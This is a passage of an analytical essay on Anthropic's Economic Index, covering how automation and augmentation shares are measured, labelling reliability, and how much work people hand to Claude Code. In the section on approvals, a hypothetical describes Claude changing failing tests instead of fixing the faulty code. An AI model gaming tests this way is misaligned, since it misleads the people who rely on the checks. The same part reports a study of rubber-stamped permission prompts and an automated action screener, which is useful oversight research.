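Leaving that conversation out would give 40% and 60%. Anthropic has used both methods. Handa and colleagues reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation, which add up to 100%. Anthropic (2026) later gave the figures for the same period as 41% and 55%, which add up to 96%. The two versions agree, since 41 is 43% of 96. According to Baselight's *Anthropic Economic Index*, a copy of the documentation for the September 2025 data, the automation percentage in that dataset also leaves out unclassified conversations.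 The difference is usually a percentage point or two, but someone who compares a figure from the dataset with one from a report could mistake it for a change in behaviour.

The boundary between a feedback loop and task iteration matters more, because the first counts as automation and the second as augmentation. In the original prompt, the person in a feedback loop mainly passes on information from outside the chat, such as an error message. But in June 2026, Anthropic illustrated the feedback loop with someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then make it more casual, which looks like task iteration under the original definitions. The example may just be loosely chosen, but if Claude labelled the wedding toast a feedback loop too, the automation share of the six conversations would rise from 33% to 50%.

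### Automation without an agent

The prompt Claude uses for labelling focuses on how the person structures requests and engages with the AI. It doesn't cover whether the AI used any tools, how many steps it took or what it changed, so automation share doesn't measure agency.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Translate this paragraph into French". This request counts as automation because the person hands over the task and does nothing more. But Claude has few decisions to make, and a chat assistant of early 2023 could have done the translation without any tool calls.

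A session in which an agent does a lot of work can still count as augmentation. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to redesign a shop's checkout page. Claude reads 30 files, rewrites several of them and runs the tests. The programmer then asks for a simpler form, then for a different order of steps, then for larger buttons. Claude might make a hundred tool calls, but the right label is task iteration, which counts as augmentation. In Anthropic's study of coding in spring 2025, which beSpacific's *Anthropic Economic Index* quotes, 21% of Claude Code conversations counted as augmentation.

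The automation share can even stay the same when someone moves from a chat assistant to an agent. For example, both ways of fixing the failing login tests count as automation. Pasting the code and errors into a chat is classed as directive if the first answer works and as a feedback loop if more errors follow. Giving a coding agent the one-line prompt is classed as directive.

Claude also has no access to what people do outside the conversation, so someone who requests a report in one message and then spends the afternoon rewriting it counts as having automated the task. Handa and colleagues acknowledge that the true share of augmentation may therefore be higher.

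### How reliable the labels are

Human raters checked 150 pattern labels for the first report and judged 90.7% of them to be the best choice. Because the sample was small, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 94%. The raters used conversations on which users had sent feedback, because Anthropic's privacy policy allows its researchers to read those, and such conversations may not be typical. Some labeling errors don't change the automation share, such as when Claude mistakes a directive conversation for a feedback loop.

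The O*NET matches are more reliable for broad groups than for individual tasks. Raters accepted 95.3% of the matches at the broadest level and 86% at the task level. Handa and colleagues also matched groups of similar conversations instead of single ones. The correlation between the two methods' results was at least 0.95 for broad occupational categories but as low as 0.47 for individual tasks. Many O*NET tasks are near-duplicates, so Claude often has to choose between descriptions that fit equally well.

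Anthropic keeps changing the model that does the labelling, which is a bigger problem for comparisons over time. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* from September 2025 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compared two models' labels for the same data. Claude Sonnet 4 put the automation share at 49%, while the older Sonnet 3.7 put it at 45%. Both models found an increase since the previous report, so the direction of that change is fairly secure, but its size is less so. The following report switched to Sonnet 4.5 and found a fall of four points, no larger than the gap between the two earlier models.

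### Whose conversations, and how much work

The conversations come from people who chose Claude, and their work differs from that of the general population. In the first sample, 37.2% of conversations matched computer and mathematical occupations, which make up about 4% of US employment. ChatGPT's users might split work between themselves and AI quite differently.

An O*NET match also doesn't identify the user's job. If someone plans their own diet with Claude, the conversation counts towards dietitians' tasks. By November 2025, Claude classified 46% of Claude.ai conversations as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. The automation share for Claude.ai therefore doesn't measure how much paid work people have automated.

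The automation share counts each conversation once, whether it produces a single sentence or a complete application, so it doesn't measure the amount of work either. Anthropic found in June 2026 that work conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. At those rates, if nine people ask for explanations and a tenth person has Claude build an app from a single request, the automation share is 10%, but the app accounts for more than 60% of the tokens.

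Token count is only a rough guide to value. Conversations that match better-paid occupations tend to use more tokens, but with large exceptions. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

Counting is harder for the first-party API, which businesses use to call Claude from their own software. Because Anthropic can't reliably group these requests into sessions, each record is one prompt and one response. An agent that makes a hundred passes through its loop could produce a hundred records, while a long chat on Claude.ai counts as one conversation. Splitting the work this way also hides much of the back-and-forth, which probably makes API use look more directive than it is.

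### Changes in method

Anthropic's dataset card (2025) lists the releases up to March 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published its fifth report. The sixth followed in June.

| Report | Period sampled | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 16–23, 2024 | First automation and augmentation shares |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | Labelling by Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| September 2025 | August 4–11, 2025 | API records and figures by country; labelling by Sonnet 4 |
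| January 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | Five new measures; labelling by Sonnet 4.5 |
| March 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | Kept the January measures |
| June 2026 | Continuous | Output labels and Cowork data |

Later reports date the first pattern figures to January 2025, although the conversations are from the December before.

In January 2026, Anthropic added measures of task complexity, the skills involved, the purpose of the conversation, Claude's success and its autonomy. These partly make up for what a simple count leaves out. To estimate complexity, for example, Claude judges how long a competent person would need without AI. It put the average at 3.3 hours for a group of software requests and 1.8 hours for a group of everyday personal ones.

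The autonomy score comes closest to measuring agency. It rates how much decision-making the person leaves to Claude, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translations score low, while building a game or a website scores high because Claude has to make many choices the person hasn't specified. The score measures something different from automation. Appel and colleagues found in November 2025 that Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average than API customers did, even though a much larger share of API use was automation. But the autonomy score doesn't count actions either, so a chat assistant that writes a whole game in one reply could score high without using a tool.

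Anthropic tested the new measures less thoroughly than the five patterns. For Claude.ai, it compared Claude's answers with those of a human researcher on a small set of conversations, then revised or dropped the measures that did badly. For the API, it used internal and synthetic data. It describes the remaining measures as "directionally accurate", so they suit comparisons between very different kinds of use but not interpreting a change of a tenth of a point.

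The switch to continuous sampling in June 2026 fixed a weakness of the earlier reports, which relied on short samples. Use of Claude varies with the calendar. Personal conversations rise from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and on April 14, the day before the US tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. The earlier samples included the week before Christmas, a week in August and a week in mid-November. Many students are on holiday in August and busy with coursework in November, so some of the difference between the August and November reports may be seasonal.

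Anthropic also began labelling what each conversation produced, using more than 30 categories. It found an output in 93% of conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). These labels distinguish a directive request for a recipe from one for an app, while the five patterns group them together.

The June report also combines chats with Cowork sessions under the name "Claude conversations". This better reflects how people now use Claude, but makes the new figures harder to compare with the old ones. If people hand over more work in Cowork than in chat, the combined automation share will rise as Cowork grows, even if nobody changes how they use chat.

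## The automation share on Claude.ai and the API

On Claude.ai, augmentation was more common than automation in four of the five samples that Anthropic took between December 2024 and February 2026. On the first-party API, about three-quarters of records counted as automation in August and November 2025, but the share then fell sharply.

| Published | Sampled | Product | Sample size | Automation (%) | Augmentation (%) |
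|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 16–23, 2024 | Claude.ai | 1 million | 41 | 56 |
| March 2025 | February and March 2025 | Claude.ai | – | Behind | Ahead |
| September 15, 2025 | August 4–11, 2025 | Claude.ai | About 1 million | 49 | 47 |
| | | API | About 1 million | 77 | – |
| January 15, 2026 | November 13–20, 2025 | Claude.ai | 1 million | 45 | 52 |
| | | API | 1 million | About 75 | – |
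| March 24, 2026 | February 5–12, 2026 | Claude.ai | 1 million | 44 | 53 |
| | | API | 1 million | Fell sharply | Rose slightly |
| June 2026 | Continuous | Chat with Cowork; API | – | None in main text | None in main text |

The Claude.ai shares include unclassified conversations in the total, while the first report's 43% and 57% exclude them. Anthropic has since reported augmentation in that first sample as both 55% and 56%, presumably because of rounding. Appel and colleagues reported in January 2026 that automation had fallen four points to 45% and augmentation had risen five points to 52%, and the August shares are calculated from those changes. The Claude.ai shares for February 2026 come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's full report.

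With a million conversations in a sample, random error in the automation share is about a tenth of a percentage point. The choice of week and labelling model affects the measured share far more.

The last headline shares cover a week in February 2026, about a month after Cowork launched. The June report came with monthly data, but its main text gives no overall automation share. In mid-November, Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed June 26 as its last update, so most of the 2026 growth in agents came after the last sample in this series.

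### The jump in August 2025

The rise between the first sample and August 2025 came entirely from directive conversations, in which the user hands over a whole task and adds little. Appel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that the share of these conversations had grown from 27% to 39%. Subtracting these figures from the automation totals shows that feedback loops fell from about 14% to 10%.

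Better code may explain the fall in feedback loops. If a program works the first time, the user has no error to paste in, and the conversation counts as directive instead. The change in tasks fits this explanation, as creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6% of conversations while debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. But feedback loop and directive conversations both count as automation, so the eight-point rise in the automation share had to come from augmentation, mostly from task iteration and learning.

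Appel and colleagues suggested that the automation share rose because improved models needed fewer follow-up requests, or because people had learned to trust Claude with whole tasks. The web search added to Claude.ai in March and the research mode added in April probably explain little of the rise, since the two kinds of research task that grew most visibly still made up less than 1% of conversations in total.

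Directive use grew across a wide range of occupational categories, so a change in the mix of tasks doesn't explain it. The increase also appeared with both labelling models, so people probably did delegate more in August.

There is much less evidence that automation overtook augmentation. The older model classified 45% of conversations as automation. If it left about as many unclassified as the newer model did, augmentation would have been about 51%, still ahead. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) used data Anthropic released for the same week and put automation at about 40% on Claude.ai and 70% on the API. Its figures may be lower because the task-level data leave out rare tasks. The paper treats 40% as similar to the first report's 43%, so by its reading automation's share did not jump.

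### The reversal in November

By November 2025, directive use had dropped to 32%. Most of the growth in augmentation came from task iteration. As in August, the change was spread across many kinds of work.

Appel and colleagues concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation, because the automation share was 45% in November, up from 41% a year earlier. They also concluded that the August figure had overstated the speed of that trend. Their reading is reasonable, but the four-point rise is no larger than the gap between the two models' labels for August.

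They also suggested that new features had encouraged people to work more closely with Claude. Between the two samples, Claude.ai gained file creation, memory that carries over between conversations, and Skills. This explanation is weak, because someone who can get a finished spreadsheet from Claude has more reason to hand over the whole job. Anthropic had also linked the August rise in delegation to new features, so new features would have to explain changes in both directions.

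The academic calendar and another change of labelling model could each have contributed to the reversal, and the published figures don't separate their effects from those of a change in user behaviour.

### Coding moves out of the chat window

A programmer who switches from Claude.ai to Claude Code leaves the Claude.ai sample and may enter the API sample. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that coding was still moving this way, and that Claude Code now made up a large share of the API traffic it sampled.

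When coding work moves from Claude.ai to coding agents, the automation share on Claude.ai can fall even while people delegate more work overall. Take a hypothetical 100 chats on Claude.ai, 40 of them about coding, with 60% of the coding chats and 40% of the others automated. The automation share is 48%. Now suppose 20 of the coding chats move to a coding agent where 79% of the work is automated, the share Anthropic found for Claude Code in spring 2025. If the rates for the remaining chats stay the same, the share on Claude.ai falls to 45%, while the share across both products rises to about 52%.

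| | Conversations | Automated | Automation share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the move** | | | |
| Coding chats | 40 | 24 | 60 |
| Other chats | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| All use | 100 | 48 | 48 |
| **After the move** | | | |
| Coding chats | 20 | 12 | 60 |
| Other chats | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| Claude.ai total | 80 | 36 | 45 |
| Coding agent | 20 | 15.8 | 79 |
| All use | 100 | 51.8 | 52 |

Claude.ai's automation share falls by three points, even though the people who stayed on it have not changed their habits. Across all use, the share rises by about four points, so anyone who looked only at Claude.ai would wrongly conclude that people were delegating less.

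The automation share would fall further if the people who delegate most left first. If 16 of the 20 departing chats had been automated, instead of 12, Claude.ai's share would end up at 40%.

But this result holds only if coding chats are more automated than other chats. Anthropic's March report describes the coding that leaves Claude.ai as "augmentative usage", which suggests that coding chats are less automated. If 30% of coding chats and 60% of other chats were automated, the starting share would again be 48%, but the same move would raise Claude.ai's share to 52.5%.

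The actual migration also looks too small to explain the November reversal. Coding falls from 40% of chats to 25% in the example, but on Claude.ai, computer and mathematical tasks, which are mostly coding, fell only from about 37% of conversations in August to 34% in November. At the example's rates, a three-point fall in coding would lower the automation share by 0.6 points, but the share fell by four. People also delegated less in other kinds of work, which makes the fall in coding an even less likely main cause.

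The size of the migration by February 2026 is harder to establish. Anthropic reported that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of Claude.ai conversations, slightly more than in November, but also that their share had fallen by 18% since August. An 18% fall to 35% implies an August share of about 43%, not 37%. Business Data Solutions notes that the February report used a newer version of the occupational codes, which may account for the mismatch. In the same report, Anthropic said these tasks' share of API traffic had grown by 14% since August.

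The migration matters mainly because it changes what the Claude.ai figures cover. As programmers move their longer jobs to Claude Code, the figures increasingly cover only the work they didn't delegate to an agent and everyone else's questions.

### More casual users

New users were arriving at the same time. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations, while coursework fell from 19% to 12% and work stayed almost level. PPC Land reported that Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising brought in many first-time users during the sample period. Holidays also affected the mix, as coursework fell by 12 points in countries where students were on a break and by 5 points elsewhere.

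Casual use could raise the augmentation share because Anthropic's learning category covers requests for information as well as explanations. A request for last night's football score may therefore count as augmentation. Anthropic noted an increase in simple questions about sport and the weather, and small rises in learning and validation accounted for February's one-point rise in augmentation.

The figures for new users, however, suggest an effect in the other direction. Business Data Solutions gives separate percentages for people who had signed up at least six months before the February sample and for everyone else, leaving out unclassified conversations.

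| Pattern | Newer users (%) | Long-standing users (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | 38.1 | 29.4 |
| Feedback loop | 11.7 | 12.1 |
| **Automation** | **49.8** | **41.5** |
| Task iteration | 24.5 | 28.2 |
| Learning | 21.3 | 24.7 |
| Validation | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| **Augmentation** | **50.2** | **58.5** |

Newer users delegate more and ask for explanations less. If their share of conversations grew by ten percentage points and nothing else changed, the automation share would rise by about 0.8 points. An influx of newcomers therefore would not have caused a move towards augmentation, and would have slightly hidden one. The change on Claude.ai between November and February was only one point, which one unusual week could produce.

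### Why API use is mostly automated

An API request usually comes from a program that sends a prompt and uses the answer, often with no person there to ask for a second draft. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share on Claude.ai, and 74% were for work, compared with 46% on Claude.ai.

Much of this work is routine. Writing personalised sales emails made up 0.47% of the November API records, drafting replies to business correspondence 0.28% and sorting emails into categories 0.23%. The share of office and administrative tasks rose by three percentage points between August and November, to 13%. API tasks were also smaller. Claude estimated that a person without AI would need an average of 1.7 hours to do one, compared with 3.1 hours for a task on Claude.ai.

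Claude rated its own work as successful in 49% of API records and 67% of Claude.ai conversations. The gap is probably due in part to people in a chat being able to correct misunderstandings. Anthropic's counting method may also contribute, since an API record may come from the middle of an unfinished job.

The same counting problem probably explains the sharp fall in February 2026. When a programmer asks Claude Code to fix a bug, many of the resulting records contain only a command's output and the model's next tool call, and it isn't obvious which of the five patterns they fit.

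Suppose businesses send 100 ordinary API requests and Claude labels 75 of them as automation. The next month they send the same 100, and one programmer also has Claude Code fix a bug, which takes 50 calls. If Claude labels 20 of those calls as automation and leaves 30 unclassified, the automation share falls from 75% to 63%, even though people delegated more work.

This is consistent with Anthropic's March report, which says that in the February data API augmentation rose only "slightly" while automation "decreased sharply". The automation, augmentation and unclassified shares must add up to 100%, so if both descriptions are right, the unclassified share must have risen a lot. Anthropic doesn't give this explanation in the report's main text, and the size of the fall in automation appears only in an appendix chart.

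Two of the most automated business uses at least doubled their share of API traffic between November and February: sales work, such as finding likely customers and drafting cold emails, and financial trading, where Claude monitored markets or proposed specific investments. The February fall therefore does not show that businesses were taking work back from Claude.

Anthropic's June 2026 report separates Claude Code from the first-party API in many of its comparisons. That should make later API figures easier to interpret but harder to compare with those from February.

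### Who hands work over

The difference between new and long-standing users contradicts one explanation for the August jump. In September 2025, Appel and colleagues suggested that people might delegate more as they gained confidence in Claude. If so, the people who had used it longest should have delegated the most. Anthropic acknowledged in March that its February findings conflicted with this idea.

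Claude also judged more of long-standing users' conversations successful, at 73.1% compared with 66.7% for newer users. The gap was about five percentage points in a regression, three when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about four when it also controlled for the model, the country and the purpose of the conversation. People may get better at working with Claude through practice, but early adopters may also have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude and dropped out of the sample.

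Those controls were applied to success but not to delegation, so some of the gap in directive use may reflect differences in what people ask for. Newer users were especially likely to ask for haikus, sports scores or help with party food, which rarely need several drafts. Long-standing users were more likely to be revising manuscripts or raising money for a start-up.

The tenure figures show that long-standing users delegate less in their conversations, but not whether they delegate less in total, because they may also delegate elsewhere. A programmer who gives whole jobs to Claude Code and uses Claude.ai to talk through a design will look like a careful collaborator in the chat data.

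People tended to automate more in countries with low scores on Anthropic's usage index, which divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means that use is in line with population. In August 2025, Singapore scored 4.6 and Canada 2.9, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2.

Low-use countries could have automated more partly because they use Claude for different tasks. Coding made up more than half of use in India, for example, but about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues therefore adjusted for each country's mix of tasks, and the low-use countries still automated more. In the November data, people in high-use countries also left fewer decisions to Claude. Among US states the relationship was not statistically significant, perhaps because states differ less from one another than countries do.

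The cause is unclear. Appel and colleagues suggest that economies at different stages of development may use AI for different things. Cost could also matter, since people who can't afford a subscription have a reason to ask for everything in one message before they reach the free plan's limit. Experience with Claude doesn't seem to explain the difference, because according to Anthropic, early adopters with technical needs still dominate the user base in poorer countries, and long-standing users generally delegate less.

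In Anthropic's June 2026 report, women's automation share was 7.3 percentage points lower than that of men in similar occupations. The comparison covered about 9,700 users who had answered a survey and whose usage Anthropic could link to their answers. The share of work done in Claude Code was also 6.3 points lower for women. If Claude Code sessions are about 35 points more automated than chats, this difference accounts for only about two of the seven points. Women made up 12% of the sample, so those surveyed may not be typical of women who use Claude.

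The difficulty of a request hardly predicts whether someone will delegate it. In November 2025, the automation share on both Claude.ai and the API was about the same for tasks that required little education as for tasks that required a lot.

### "AI mostly augments" and "automation has won"

People have used the Index to support both claims. The first is true of Claude.ai in a narrow sense, since augmentation led automation in every sample but one. The lead was 15 percentage points in the first sample and 9 in February 2026.

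That lead depends on counting requests for information as augmentation. In February, these requests, classified as learning, made up between a fifth and a quarter of Claude.ai conversations. Without them, augmentation falls to about 30%, below the 44% for automation. When people wanted Claude to produce or improve something, they handed the task over more often than they worked on it with Claude. Only 45% of the conversations were for work, so the overall lead can't show that AI mostly augments people in their jobs.

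Business Standard's *35% of Claude users see AI doing most of their work* makes the more limited claim that Claude augments more than it replaces human effort in tasks tied to better-paid occupations. The evidence comes from Anthropic's June report, which compared work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations with those matched to the worst-paid third. In the better-paid group, users sent 1.53 times as many messages and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each reply. These figures show that people stayed involved in the more valuable work, but not that most of those conversations were augmentation, because feedback loops also involve many messages.

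The claim that automation has overtaken augmentation relies mainly on API data. Automation already accounted for 77% of API use in August 2025, when Anthropic first measured it, and slightly less in November. These figures don't support the website Live in the Future's claim that business use shifted from mostly augmentation to mostly automation in the second half of 2025. Businesses may have automated less before August, but the Index has no earlier API data.

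On Claude.ai, automation led only in August, by two percentage points, and probably only because Anthropic had changed the labelling model. The API figures are better evidence that businesses which build Claude into their software use it mainly to automate tasks, but they don't cover how employees of those businesses use Claude in chat.

A combined automation share for Claude.ai and the API depends on how many records come from each. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* pools the August samples to measure how exposed occupations are to AI. With the published shares, pooling gives an automation share of about 63%, but only because Anthropic drew roughly as many records from the API as from Claude.ai. If actual use were four Claude.ai conversations for every API record, the combined share would be about 55%. Even with the right proportions, a chat and an API record would not be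 comparable units of work.

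## How much work people hand over in Claude Code

Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from the first prompt to the last, so its Claude Code studies show what people leave to an agent in more detail than the API figures do. It published four of these studies between April 2025 and June 2026. They use different measures, so their results don't form a single series.

| Study | Data from | Sample | Main measure |
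|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | April 6–13, 2025 | 500,000 coding interactions in Claude Code and Claude.ai | Automation share |
| February 2026 | September 2025 to February 2026 | All interactive Claude Code sessions | Length of turns, approvals, interruptions |
| June 2026, on expertise | October 2025 to April 2026 | About 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions | Who makes the decisions |
| June 2026, Economic Index | Spring 2026 | Claude Code, chat and Cowork | Autonomy score |

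### Claude Code and chat in April 2025

Anthropic first compared Claude Code with Claude.ai when Claude Code was a research preview about six weeks old. Half of the sample came from Claude Code and half from coding conversations on Claude.ai's free and Pro plans. Claude sorted the sample into the five patterns of the Economic Index.

The automation share was 79% in Claude Code and 49% in chat. Both kinds of automation were more common in Claude Code. Directive use was 43.8% in Claude Code and 27.5% in chat, and feedback loops were 35.8% and 21.3%.

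Nearly half of Claude Code's automation therefore consisted of feedback loops, in which the person still has to report errors or check results. Anthropic acknowledged that this differs from the usual meaning of automation and said it would probably have to extend its categories to suit agents. If only directive use counts as handing work over, the gap between the two products shrinks from 30 percentage points to 16.

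Some of that gap may come from who used the product. People who install a preview of a coding agent probably want to delegate more than the average chat user. Start-up projects made up about a third of Claude Code conversations, a larger share than on Claude.ai. The study left out the Team and Enterprise plans and did not compare the same people, or the same tasks, in both products.

The study also gives some evidence on whether moving coding to agents lowers the automation share on Claude.ai. Among chats, feedback loops were 18.3 points more common in coding than in other work, and directive use was 11.2 points less common, so coding chats were about seven points more automated than the rest, at least in spring 2025. With that gap, the hypothetical move of 20 coding chats described earlier would lower Claude.ai's share by about one point, not three.

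### How long a turn lasts

For the February 2026 study, Anthropic timed each turn from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Over several months, the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable.

The longest turns nearly doubled in length, while typical use hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, then fell to about 42. A typical session has about four turns, so a turn this long would occur in roughly one session in 250 if such turns were spread evenly.

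Time is also an imprecise measure of how much work someone has handed over. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, and one of Anthropic's speed settings makes Claude write 2.5 times as fast. Subagents also shorten turns, because four of them working in parallel do 40 minutes of work in a ten-minute turn. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns.

The decline after January probably reflects new users. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February. If the new users took as many turns as existing users but none of the very long ones, the longest 0.1% of all turns would be the longest 0.2% of existing users' turns. That threshold is lower, so the figure would fall even if nobody changed their habits. Anthropic also suggests that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

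The rise before January was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models can't be the only cause, and that growing trust, harder tasks and improvements to the product probably contributed. The lack of jumps is a fair argument against any sudden effect from a new model, but people may need weeks or months to find out what a new model can do, which would also produce a smooth curve.

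An independent dataset suggests that the growth did not continue at the same pace. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected coding-agent sessions that programmers agreed to record in public projects. In data gathered up to September 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 20 seconds and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. The comparison is rough because these programmers aren't a random sample of Claude Code's users, but the longest turns would have lasted several hours by then if they had kept doubling every three months.

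### Why approvals and interruptions rise together

People give Claude Code more freedom as they use it more. In the February study, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

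The two trends are compatible because programmers who use auto-approve interrupt Claude over some of the steps they would previously have declined. Suppose Claude is fixing failing login tests and decides to change the tests instead of the faulty code. A programmer who approves each step sees the proposed edit and declines it without interrupting Claude. A programmer who uses auto-approve sees the edit in the log and has to interrupt Claude to object.

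The move to auto-approve probably doesn't account for the whole rise in interruptions. If it were the only cause, people would have to interrupt about 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others to produce the observed averages (assuming sessions of equal length). A gap that large seems unlikely. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks and may have a better sense of when to step in.

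The experienced users in this data are also an unusual group. The curves cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who didn't trust the agent had probably stopped using it long before then, so some of what looks like growing trust may be distrustful users leaving. The product's settings also mattered, because manual approval was the default at the time and users had to find the alternative.

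Claude classified the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. People most often interrupted to correct Claude or supply technical context it lacked (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. In 7%, the person already had enough help to carry on alone.

Claude Code can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that it did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of these stops, it offered a choice between approaches. Baumann and colleagues instead found that Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted agents in 4.5%. The two studies covered different people and periods and used different classifiers, so it isn't clear how often the agent asks.

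### Approving without looking

In the February figures, a session with manual approval counts as more closely supervised than one without. Newer data cast doubt on this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic suspects that many people approve prompts without reading them.

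Researchers gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model that screens actions in automatic mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were working in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer with a real project. Anthropic also ran the study while preparing to make automatic mode the default. Neither point easily explains why testers refused less often as they saw more prompts, a pattern we would expect if people stop reading them.

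Many users had already stopped approving every step. In June 2026, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all permission checks. About 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told Claude to stop asking about shell commands, the typed commands that run programs. About half of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands to run without approval. The share of sessions on full auto-approve in the February study therefore understates how many actions ran without a person reviewing them.

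Automatic mode has been the default for most subscribers since August 14, 2026, so a new auto-approve curve would be weak evidence of how trust grows.

### People plan, Claude carries out

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who makes the decisions within a session, using a sample that covered about 235,000 people. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and sorted them into planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributed each decision to the user or to itself.

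In a hypothetical session, a shop owner wants customers to be able to download their invoices. She decides that the shop needs a download page and that the invoices should be PDFs, and Claude decides that the page will cover the past two years, so she makes two of the three planning decisions. She also insists on naming each file by its invoice number, which is one of the five execution decisions. Claude makes the other four by choosing the files to edit, the software library, the database query and the tests.

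She made 67% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, close to the study's averages of about 70% and 20%.

Claude took about 10 actions per prompt on average, and sometimes over 100. It took about 8 when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

The averages cover all seven months, so they don't show whether people handed over more decisions as the models improved. They also give every decision the same weight, though choosing the wrong database may cause months of trouble and a file's name rarely matters.

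### Who gets more out of a prompt

People who know their subject hand over more work per prompt. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. A prompt typically led to 5 actions and about 600 words of output in novice sessions, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The gap remained among sessions with similar work, value and models.

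Expertise here means knowledge of the task, not of Claude or programming. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert on a reconciliation script if she knows exactly which rules it must follow. A plausible reason for the pattern is that she can put those rules in her first prompt, so Claude can do more before it needs further input from her.

Experts also succeeded more often. Anthropic called a session a verified success if Claude judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher had them in 28% to 33%. Most of the benefit came from a working knowledge of the subject, and mastery added little.

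The link between expertise and success may be partly circular, because Claude rated both from the same transcript. Its expertise rating considered whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round, so a person whose session went badly may have looked less expert. The researchers checked some of their labels against automatic records, and over 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or changing code did show code changes. They had no such check on whether the finished work was useful to the person afterwards.

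In Claude Code, experienced users and subject experts gave the agent more autonomy. This fits the earlier suggestion that long-standing users who delegate little on Claude.ai may be delegating elsewhere.

### Less bug fixing

The kind of work in Claude Code changed quickly between October 2025 and April 2026.

| Main purpose of the session | October 2025 (%) | April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing broken code | 33 | 19 |
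| Operating software, such as deploying or monitoring it | 14 | 21 |
| Writing documents and analysing data | About 10 | About 20 |

Better models could explain why bug fixing fell as a share of sessions. Claude may write code with fewer faults, or it may find and repair them in the same session, so the person doesn't need to open another. The share would also fall if new users had other interests. The number of bug-fixing sessions may have grown even as the share fell, since Claude Code had at least twice as many users by the end of the period.

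The tasks also seem to have become larger. The researchers estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average estimate rose by 27%. Anthropic describes these prices as coarse and uses them only for comparison. The estimates rose for most kinds of work, including by about 32% for bug fixing, so the change in the mix of tasks can't be the whole cause.

### One blog post, 13 exchanges or one prompt

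The June 2026 Economic Index compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork using the autonomy score, which runs from 1 to 5. Claude Code averaged 0.37 points higher than the other two combined. The gap is clear but not enormous, as if 37 of every 100 sessions had scored one level higher. It appeared in 26 of the 31 types of output and reached 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same tasks. The rest came from a different mix of outputs, such as fewer explanations. The use of Claude Code to build software, which leaves many choices open, therefore does not fully explain its higher score.

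Blog posts are the clearest example. In chat and Cowork, the median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth. In Claude Code, the median such session had one prompt from a person, although Anthropic found the requests were similar.

A person who gives Claude Code a single prompt may still provide as much guidance as a chat user does over several messages, because Claude Code can read earlier posts, notes and a file of standing instructions from the project folder. Someone who writes blog posts with a coding agent has probably also set up a routine for it. They may also edit the text afterwards, which the session wouldn't record.

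Claude Code sessions were also more likely to use Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, which served 54% of them and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. When Anthropic compared only conversations that ran on Sonnet, the mid-range line, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model. That is plausible, but the people who choose Claude Code also differ from other users, and the comparison doesn't separate their habits from the effect of the product. The comparison may also understate the difference between agents and chat assistants, because it groups Cowork, which is itself an agent, with chat.

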